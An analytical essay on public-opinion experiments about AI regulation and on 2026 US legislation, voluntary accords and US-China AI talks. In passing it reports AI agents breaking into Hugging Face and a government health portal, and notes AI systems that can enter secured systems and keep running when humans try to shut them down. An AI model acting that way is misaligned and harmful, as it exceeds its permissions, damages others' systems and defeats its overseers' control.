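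Someone who picks Proposal 1 may want safety, trust governments more than companies, or dislike international rules, and researchers cannot tell which from a single choice. But the features vary at random, so another respondent might see the safety proposal come from technology firms and apply internationally. Across all the pairs, any advantage from government authorship or from national rules therefore helps safety-first and innovation-first proposals equally. Averaging over the pairs cancels these advantages and leaves only the effect of the proposals' purpose.

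Each of the 14,239 respondents judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, for a total of 256,302 proposals. People chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time. Their 12-point advantage was roughly four times as large as the gap between government and company authorship or between international and national rules.

Safety-first proposals must have won about 60% of their direct contests against innovation-first proposals, a wider margin than the 12-point gap suggests. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. When both put safety first, one had to lose, so safety-first proposals won exactly half of those contests. To reach 56% overall, they had to win about 60% of the contests against innovation-first proposals (0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 60.5 = 56). By the same calculation, government proposals beat company proposals, and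 international proposals beat national ones, only about 53% of the time.

Respondents also chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time. This doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. Being listed first helped a proposal about twice as much as being international did, which suggests that many people had no strong view on where the rules should apply.

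About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check that asked about their news sources but told them to ignore the question and select only "Radio" and "TikTok". Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers seem to have weakened the effects rather than created them.

### Differences between countries

The survey firm Dynata interviewed at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries in December 2025. The results vary a good deal between countries, which the overall averages don't show.

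| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | International or national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
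| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

The United States and China, whose participation matters most to a treaty on advanced AI, are the two countries where people do not prefer international to national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg say that citizens generally prefer international governance, which is true of the combined sample but not of these two countries. They suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. It may also matter that the United States and China can regulate the leading AI companies with their own laws, whereas Brazil and South Africa cannot.

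Chinese respondents leaned towards safety. If they had no preference, a result at least that far from zero would occur about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Without the survey weights, the figure falls below the cut-off. The true preference is probably positive but small. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, had earlier used a conjoint experiment in several countries to test whether economic as well as moral concerns make people want to restrict or prohibit AI. Lundgren and Tallberg cite that work in suggesting that economic growth matters more in China and India than in the richer countries.

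People favoured international rules more clearly for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing, perhaps because weapons cross borders more readily than hiring software. If so, they might also favour international rules for the most powerful AI systems, whose failures could harm other countries. But the experiment did not ask about such systems, and the American and Chinese results give some reason to doubt that they would.

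### What frightened people want

Respondents more strongly preferred putting safety first if they saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Perceived risk made less difference to whether they preferred governments to companies, or international rules to national ones. People who are worried about AI seem to want it to be safer without being much more particular about who makes it safer, so either a technical safeguard or an enforceable limit could satisfy them.

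This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment. The researchers assigned the proposals at random, but they could not randomly assign fear of AI. People who fear AI may differ from others in many ways, so a campaign that frightened the public might not produce the same pattern.

Political ideology made no clear difference to any of the three preferences, but social position did. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly, and government authority more strongly, than others did. Officials and company executives come mostly from this group, so they may misjudge how much the public values innovation if they trust their instincts. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so another study should check it before anyone relies on it.

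The preference for government over companies also depended on how long people had been answering. The three subjects came in random order, and the preference was 4 points stronger on the second subject and 3 points stronger on the third than on the first. Since the average gap was only about 3 points, people must have had little preference between governments and companies when they started. The preference for international rules was also about 3 points stronger on the third subject than on the first. The preference for safety did not change significantly, so people apparently had it before the survey and formed the other preferences while answering.

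Respondents also rated each proposal on a seven-point scale, and even the less popular versions scored above the midpoint. Someone who chose a safety-first rule over an innovation-first rule did not necessarily object to the innovation-first rule. A government that adopted the less popular version of any of these features might therefore meet little resistance.

The experiment also described rules only by their purpose. A rule for "people's safety against AI harms" could require an off switch or ban a whole class of systems, and respondents had to imagine which. The experiment shows that people prioritize the goal that safeguards and limits share, but not which of the two they would choose.

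### How many countries join, and who leads

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, looked more closely at the design of an international agreement. They surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. All the proposals in their conjoint experiment were international, and each combined four features:

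- 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries would take part.
- The United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together would lead the drafting.
- Enforcement would be global, multilateral or domestic, or there would be none.
- The agreement would deal with user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general.

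The number of participating countries mattered most, and people preferred broad participation. They preferred the United Nations to lead, which held across the six countries, and strongly supported some forms of enforcement. Gallego and colleagues presented these as early results, in slides that show the average choice rates only as a chart. Most rates seem to lie between about 40% and 55%, so no single feature decided the typical choice.

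Respondents liked an agreement better when more countries accepted the same obligations, which suggests that they care about reciprocity. They may also have thought that a larger agreement would work better. But the number of members is a crude measure of whether rival countries will limit their own AI development. An agreement among 40 countries that included every country with a serious AI industry would be far more useful for limiting advanced AI than one among 160 that left out the United States and China. Respondents may have assumed that the larger agreement included the main AI countries.

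The preference for United Nations leadership fits other evidence about trust. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and their rival's government least. The European Union, technology companies and research institutions ranked in between. A neutral sponsor could therefore make a treaty easier to accept in both countries, even if American and Chinese negotiators wrote most of it. Li also found that people who supported international cooperation and saw AI as good for society trusted many institutions more, including the rival's. Li suggests that emphasising shared benefits might narrow the gap, but the comparisons were not randomised, so they can't show whether optimism about AI produces trust or trusting people are simply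 more optimistic.

Support for enforcement is more surprising because the researchers had thought that some publics might be reluctant to give up sovereignty. In the Fathom poll, American support for international cooperation on AI fell when respondents were told that the United States would have to cede control. That wording mentions only what Americans would lose, whereas "global enforcement" suggests a penalty for any country that cheats.

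Enforcement is also different from verification, since a treaty can threaten severe penalties without having any means of detecting violations. People who chose global enforcement may have assumed that somebody would check compliance. Neither conjoint experiment varied inspections, so their results can't be used to estimate how many supporters a treaty would gain by promising, for example, to detect a secret training run within three months.

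The two studies got different results on international rules partly because they offered different alternatives. Lundgren and Tallberg let people choose national rules instead, and Americans showed no clear preference while Chinese respondents chose national rules. Gallego and colleagues asked which international agreement people liked better, so someone who wanted no agreement still had to pick one. A Chinese respondent could prefer national rules and still want the United Nations to lead any international agreement.

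Gallego and colleagues also asked people which AI risks worried them. Autonomous weapons and job losses were the most common answers, but in the experiment people were more likely to choose agreements that protected user data. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that people may expect governance to be more effective on privacy. If so, a treaty's popularity depends both on how much people worry about the danger and on whether they believe the treaty would work.

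### Weapons that rivals are already building

In AI policy, researchers have tested how a rival affects public support most directly for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about these weapons and found that a majority opposed them, including a majority of military personnel. People who were unsure also leaned towards caution. Her results supported campaigners for a ban, who had said that such weapons offended the public conscience.

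Horowitz (2016) argued in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* that this opposition depended on circumstances. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question but randomly gave some respondents extra information. Those who learned that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons became significantly more supportive of the United States developing them too. Opposition also weakened when the weapons offered a greater military advantage than the alternatives.

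The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that Horowitz later made a stronger claim, that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. His experiments don't show this. A significant rise in support shows that some people changed their minds, but others may have kept their objections, and some who changed sides may have done so with regret.

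Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, disputed Horowitz's reading of public opinion. They disagree partly about what a poll on weapons should measure. What people think of a weapon in itself may matter more to a legal argument about conscience than what they would accept under threat. Horowitz's question is more useful for predicting whether a ban would keep its support after a rival began to break it, because politicians would have to defend the ban in that situation.

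If Horowitz's result also holds for advanced AI, support for a unilateral American pause would fall whenever people heard that Chinese laboratories were continuing development. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, more people wanted fast AI development after considering the threat of Chinese leadership, but the survey had no randomly assigned comparison group that heard nothing about China. Horowitz's experiment had a better design, but it concerned autonomous weapons, and people may react differently to a general-purpose AI model than to a military tool.

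The result is weaker evidence about support for a mutual limit. Someone who wants autonomous weapons because an enemy is building them might willingly give them up if the enemy did. To test this, researchers would have to tell one random group that the rival had agreed to stop, another that inspectors had confirmed it had stopped, and a third that it was still building. If the first two groups supported restraint more than the third, rivalry would be a reason for people to want an agreement as well as a reason to arm. The Cold War polls suggest that many Americans thought this way about nuclear weapons, since they distrusted the Soviet Union and still wanted cuts on both sides.

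The RAND survey fits that interpretation, although it was not an experiment. Sargent and colleagues found that people who gave more importance to American leadership in AI were more likely to trust a multinational partnership to run the most capable systems. Each extra point on the ten-point importance scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of choosing the partnership over "none of the above". These people were also more likely to choose the US government or private firms, so they may simply have more opinions about who should run AI. Still, the results give no sign that valuing American leadership makes people reject shared institutions.

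### When safeguards make a project acceptable

The substitution effect is a fall in support for limits caused by the prospect of a technical solution. An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether safeguards make people more willing to see a worrying AI project go ahead, which is one step in that process.

In May 2024 the researchers asked 525 AI researchers and 768 members of the American public to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future. In the scenario, they have come to believe that the company's largest AI model has subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel. One randomly assigned group read nothing more. A second group read that there were no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely for the AI, and a third read that there were safeguards. All respondents then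 rated their support for or opposition to the project on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What respondents read | Public in support | Public opposed | Public average | AI researchers' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 34% | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| No safeguards exist | 21% | 60% | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Safeguards exist | 48% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Among the public, average support was 0.95 points higher when people were told that safeguards existed than when they were told that safeguards were missing. Most of this difference came from the second group, whose average support was about 0.74 points lower than that of a group that read nothing. Hearing that safeguards existed raised the public's average by only 0.21 points and the AI researchers' by almost nothing compared with reading nothing, and this increase was not statistically significant in the combined sample.

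Many respondents may have assumed that a responsible company would have some protections, so they learned something new only when told there were none. If so, a developer might gain little public goodwill by announcing a safeguard but lose a lot if it turned out to have none. Alternatively, people may not have thought about safeguards until the researchers mentioned them, and then disliked a company that had been careless.

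The experiment does not directly test the substitution effect. Its safeguards protected the AI from suffering, not people from the AI. Respondents judged one company's project rather than a law or treaty, and a person can support a project while wanting strict rules for it. The scenario also cast respondents as employees, who might feel more loyal to the project than ordinary voters would.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that people do not see safeguards and regulation as alternatives. Among the public, 85% agreed that developers should introduce safeguards now against the risks of AI with subjective experience, and 66% agreed that governments should regulate it now. If the same people answered both questions, at least half the sample agreed with both. The gap was wider among AI researchers, 68% of whom supported safeguards now and 41% regulation now. Many of the people best placed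 to tell the public about technical solutions therefore want them without a law, at least for this risk.

### The same worry about geoengineering

Climate researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Critics fear that even talking about it will weaken support for cutting emissions, much as critics of SDI feared that hope for a missile shield would weaken support for arms cuts.

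*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016) tested whether learning about aerosol injection makes people do less to cut emissions. More than 650 participants could spend real money on carbon offsets, and some of them first learned about the technology. They spent more on offsets than the others did. The data suggested that they saw the technology as a threat, and its existence may have persuaded them that the climate problem was serious.

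In *Framing of geoengineering affects support for climate change mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found that American participants worried less about climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions when geoengineering was described as a major solution. Describing it as disastrous also reduced support. The substitution effect therefore appeared under some descriptions of the technology, and critics had predicted the effect of the optimistic one.

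The studies measured different things, since paying for carbon offsets is a personal act and support for mitigation is an opinion. Still, a technical solution plausibly has two opposing effects, and the result depends on which is stronger. It can make the danger look more manageable, which weakens the case for limits. It can also alarm people, either because the solution itself is frightening or because they assume experts would consider something so drastic only in an emergency.

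Most AI safeguards would probably alarm people less than geoengineering does. Few people would find an off switch or a safety test frightening, so good news about them might do little except reassure people. That would make the substitution effect more likely for AI than the experiment with carbon offsets implies. But announcing a defensive technology, such as an AI model that finds software flaws so that defenders can repair them, might increase demand for limits by reminding people what attackers could do.

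Many people already distrust AI companies, which is another difference from climate change and could reduce the effect, because they may discount a company's claim to have solved the safety problem. The effect could be larger if the claim came from someone they trust more, perhaps independent scientists or a president they support.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would randomly assign people to read that scientists expect to be able to keep advanced AI under control, that efforts to do so have stalled, or nothing about safety research. All three groups would then say whether the United States should join an agreement with China, verified by inspections, not to build more powerful systems. Lower support in the optimistic group than in the group that read nothing would be a substitution effect. If researchers compared only the optimistic and pessimistic groups, they could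 mistake the effect of bad news for the effect of good news, as the experiment on AI suffering showed.

The sample would have to be large. If support started at about 50%, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people split three ways could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 points or more. A small study that found no effect would therefore not rule out a 5-point fall, which could decide a close vote.

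People also usually answer within minutes of reading the text, with nobody arguing against it. In politics, they would hear the promise many times, along with its critics. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or the critics could cancel it. To test this, researchers could interview the same people again a few weeks later and give some of them a rebuttal from scientists who doubted that the technology would work.

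A fourth group could help explain any fall in support. People who hear good news about safety research might turn against a limit because they think it is unnecessary, or because they fear it would stop the research. The fourth group would read the same good news but also learn that the agreement exempts safety work. If support recovered in this group, fear for the research would be the more likely explanation. Negotiators could address that fear by writing the exemption into the treaty, but they could do much less if the public thought engineers had already solved the problem.

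## What lawmakers, governments and AI companies have backed

Governments have acted mostly on safeguards. The European Union and several American states require AI developers to assess and report dangers, while the White House has relied on voluntary promises and tried to block some of the state laws. Members of Congress have proposed bans and pauses on the most advanced systems, but Congress has passed none. The limit with the widest support among congressional leaders is on chip sales to China, which doesn't depend on any promise from China.

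### What officials tell pollsters

Surveys of officials are weaker evidence than polls of the public because they reach few people, and those who answer may be unusually interested in AI.

In March 2026 an anonymous poll asked Ohio's 132 state legislators who should regulate AI, and 40 answered. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 73% of the Democrats who answered chose the federal government and 7% the states, while 28% of the Republicans chose the federal government and 40% the states. These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% is probably 11 people. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 40 from a legislature of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points. At most, the poll shows that some Ohio Republicans disagreed with Donald Trump, who wants to keep the states out of AI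 regulation.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. A majority supported government oversight of AI. Support was stronger among Democrats, but by the second survey a majority of Republicans also supported it. The ABC poll of October 2026 found the same partisan pattern among the public. But the officials may have had different rules in mind. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of state legislators with case studies, found that much early state legislation dealt with the public sector's own use of AI.

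HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of the congressional aides who answered a survey wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI regulation, with almost no difference between Republicans (57.5%) and Democrats (57%). Few people would object to an option described as "reasonable", so the wording may have raised that figure. The respondents came from a workforce of about 12,000 with an average age of 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), and the lawmakers they work for may vote differently. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* is also based on a survey of senior staff, despite its headline.

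Public statements by members of Congress are much more partisan. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* collected public statements and bills from as many members as possible, and found that Democrats mostly wanted more guardrails while Republicans mostly favoured a hands-off approach. Public statements can reflect what party leaders want as well as members' own views, so the partisan gap may be narrower in private. In April 2026, members of both parties voiced fears about AI at a House roundtable, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026).

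Over half of the 111 national security practitioners and policymakers in one survey thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute (Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). The respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and serving officials (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the figure might be higher now. But the respondents were a selected group, and a person who finds the risk unacceptable could want a treaty, better engineering or both.

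The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked experts about a binding treaty, but not whether they wanted one. Forty-three per cent expected a treaty to concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, possibly because they were thinking of nuclear agreements that limited the number of countries with weapons. That expectation could be a reason to support a treaty, because fewer developers are easier to inspect, or a reason to oppose one.

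Few British MPs thought that existing regulators, on which their government has relied, were equipped to govern AI. In May 2023, YouGov surveyed more than 100 MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, reports that 6% believed those regulators had the necessary skills and expertise, including 7% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour members. The rest may have included MPs who were undecided. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

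### Voluntary safeguards and the pressure of competition

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor who finds a problem can embarrass a company but cannot stop it from releasing a model, so the accord still depends on the companies, which most Americans distrust.

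Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can weaken a voluntary promise. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under a new version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses while its rivals carry on can lose customers and influence, and a country considering a unilateral pause faces the same problem.

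A reasonable defence of the change is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But every company that is behind or only slightly ahead can make the same argument, so nobody would pause when the race is close.

In September, two months after the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Any company can adopt this voluntary safeguard alone, but the other two steps need competitors and foreign governments to take part.

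### Safeguards required by law

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these promises. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The law mainly requires safeguards, but the power to withdraw a model is an enforceable limit.

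California, Illinois and New York have also passed laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws let companies build more powerful systems as long as they disclose how they manage the danger.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with laws deemed onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

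Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main bill for a national standard, in the House on 23 July 2026. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest projects reach. They would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

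The two sponsors have since diverged on how far the law should override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their first draft would have suspended state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In November Trahan released a revised outline that would let stronger state laws stand and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If he withdraws, a bill with stronger safeguards could have less Republican support.

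### Bills to ban, pause or shut down AI

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table shows the range of approaches, using proposals that Crowell & Moring or Lau and colleagues describe. Lawmakers had announced the two proposals marked "planned" but had not introduced them by mid-November.

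| Proposal | Main provisions | Kind of proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, audits and safety assessments; emergency suspension of a model | Required safeguard, with a limit for emergencies |
| AI Kill Switch Act (planned) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down; the government can order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Required safeguard, with a limit for emergencies |
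| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lets people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking | Legal liability, which gives companies a reason to adopt safeguards |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | No models capable of designing better ones until federal guardrails are in place | National cap |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence; a pause in advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | National cap and pause |
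| AI OVERWATCH Act, as revised | No sales of the most advanced chips to China, and no remote access to them | Limit on a rival |

The first two proposals are close to the "guardrails" that 66% of voters preferred to a temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Both let the government stop a system when something has gone badly wrong or is about to. Voters who want safeguards but dislike bans might accept this power because it affects one dangerous model rather than the whole industry.

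Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Current AI systems can already do some of this, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The bill could therefore cover models much closer to today's than the superintelligence described to voters in the Bryson Gillette poll, which would outperform humans at nearly everything. The 58% of voters in that poll who opposed companies building superintelligence may not all support this bill.

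Any of these bills would need Republican votes. In the November elections Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Under current Senate rules, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed one, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected. A ban is unlikely to attract that many. Incident reporting has a better chance. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to help write such legislation.

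Chip controls could pass sooner. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Many politicians agree on restraining China even though they are divided over restraining American companies, and the AI Policy Institute has found the same preference among voters.

### What the United States and China have agreed

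The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November.

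ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Neither mentions a limit on what either country may build.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. He met Xi again in Shenzhen in November, and on 20 November he told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails could be anything from shared testing advice to a cap on the most powerful systems, though a cap looks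 unlikely given Trump's speech against "globalist regulation" the same week.

Even the incident channel depends on domestic law. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, though the FRONTIER Act would create one. The national safeguard and the international agreement support each other here, so politicians who block the reporting requirement also weaken the agreement.

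Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even when relations are tense, as long as it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

### The argument that slowing down helps China

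Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China lead. The argument is most persuasive when the American lead is short. If China is a few months behind, an American pause of the same length could give the lead away, and the leading country will probably have more influence over any later rules. On this view, a unilateral pause also wouldn't make Chinese models any safer.

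A serious objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is that, as Crowell & Moring describe it, the bill would end its pause once the United States had set up a safety agency, without requiring anything of China. Congress would control how long the pause lasted. Supporters could argue that it might be short if Congress acted quickly, but delays there are common.

The objection is much weaker against audits and incident reports. A company doesn't have to halt its research to report that its agent has broken into somebody's computer. Compliance takes a modest amount of extra work, which would decide the race only if the United States' lead is very small.

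The administration's approval of chip sales to China also weakens its argument that safety audits would endanger the American lead. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the most advanced model it was allowed to sell there. In November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips, but also that China would make its own if America refused. He may be right about that, but the American chips could still help China catch up.

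### The argument for mutual restraint

Supporters of pacing reply that the purpose of an agreement is to include China. Amodei makes global cooperation his third step, recognising that American restraint alone would not be enough. Each country has an interest in stopping the other from carelessly building a system that could escape control, and the only way to do that without coercion is to accept the same limit. The United States may also have more to offer while it is ahead, because by slowing down it would give up something China wants.

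McGuire's point about the size of the lead is a reason to doubt this. A country that expects to catch up may see a freeze as a way to keep it permanently in second place. China might then refuse a limit, or accept one and cheat. Negotiators would have to offer it more than equal rules, perhaps access to chips or to the benefits of AI, but Congress leans toward tighter chip controls.

Verification is also difficult because inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what a large cluster of chips is training. Supporters of mutual restraint can start with the incident channel, which is easier to check because each side could see whether the other reports accidents that become public anyway. This would be a low-risk test of a rival's willingness to share bad news, but reporting small incidents honestly would not prove that a country would keep a promise to stop its most valuable research.

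### The argument for faster defence

A third group wants to spread defensive technology quickly. Its best argument is that attackers will include criminals, as well as governments that never sign any agreement, so using AI to fix flaws in a hospital's software makes the hospital safer whether or not the United States and China reach one. Some proposals in Congress call for public-private partnerships that would use AI to detect attacks and patch weaknesses, according to Crowell & Moring.

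Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Mauro's readers that he feared large companies and the government would get effective cyber tools while water systems, rural power companies and local governments would not. He wanted a programme that gave these weaker defenders priority, and he wanted talks with China as well as better defences.

The defensive case is weaker as an argument for building more powerful models as fast as possible, because such models can also help attackers. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American AI agents rather than a Chinese attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. American companies could have prevented these incidents by controlling their own systems better, which is the purpose of required safeguards.

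### Why policy differs from majority opinion

For most of 2026, few people in Congress expected it to act on AI. In an April survey of senior staff, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the end of the session, while 43% thought protections for children online were likely to pass (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). In July, only 33 working days remained on which both chambers would meet (Duball, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, 2026). Even if most people support AI safety rules in a poll, politicians lose little by ignoring that support if voters choose between candidates on other issues.

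LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found that lawmakers of both parties proposed policies after the summer's AI hacking incidents. In one November exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

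According to Lau and colleagues, voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The evidence of a mandate for safety rules is less clear, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres and the ballot measures covered only data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permit rules and protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. Politicians may respond to the election by lowering electricity bills while leaving AI models unregulated.

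Party leaders have also overridden their own members. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. But on 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill may have had other opponents, but the timing suggests that the letter mattered. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning, though primaries depend on many things and the result does not show what voters thought of his AI policy.

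Lobbying is another common explanation. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues that Congress has depended more on companies, lobbyists and outside groups for technical advice since it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the respondents to the national security survey also feared that the government's reliance on industry expertise left it open to regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

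Industry lobbying does not always succeed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue that its own economist expects from faster AI adoption. Connecticut's governor still signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the group had asked him to veto it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote was a heavier defeat for the industry. Lobbyists may have more success changing the details of a bill than stopping a popular one, but that influence is much harder to see in the record.

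Some of the delay comes from people who agree that AI needs rules but disagree about who should make them. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year suspension of state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, Fiefia, the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate all wanted more oversight. Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and the states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety, while CCIA wanted one standard that companies could follow everywhere. A poll on whether AI should be regulated will count all three as supporters, even though their disagreement could prevent a law from passing.

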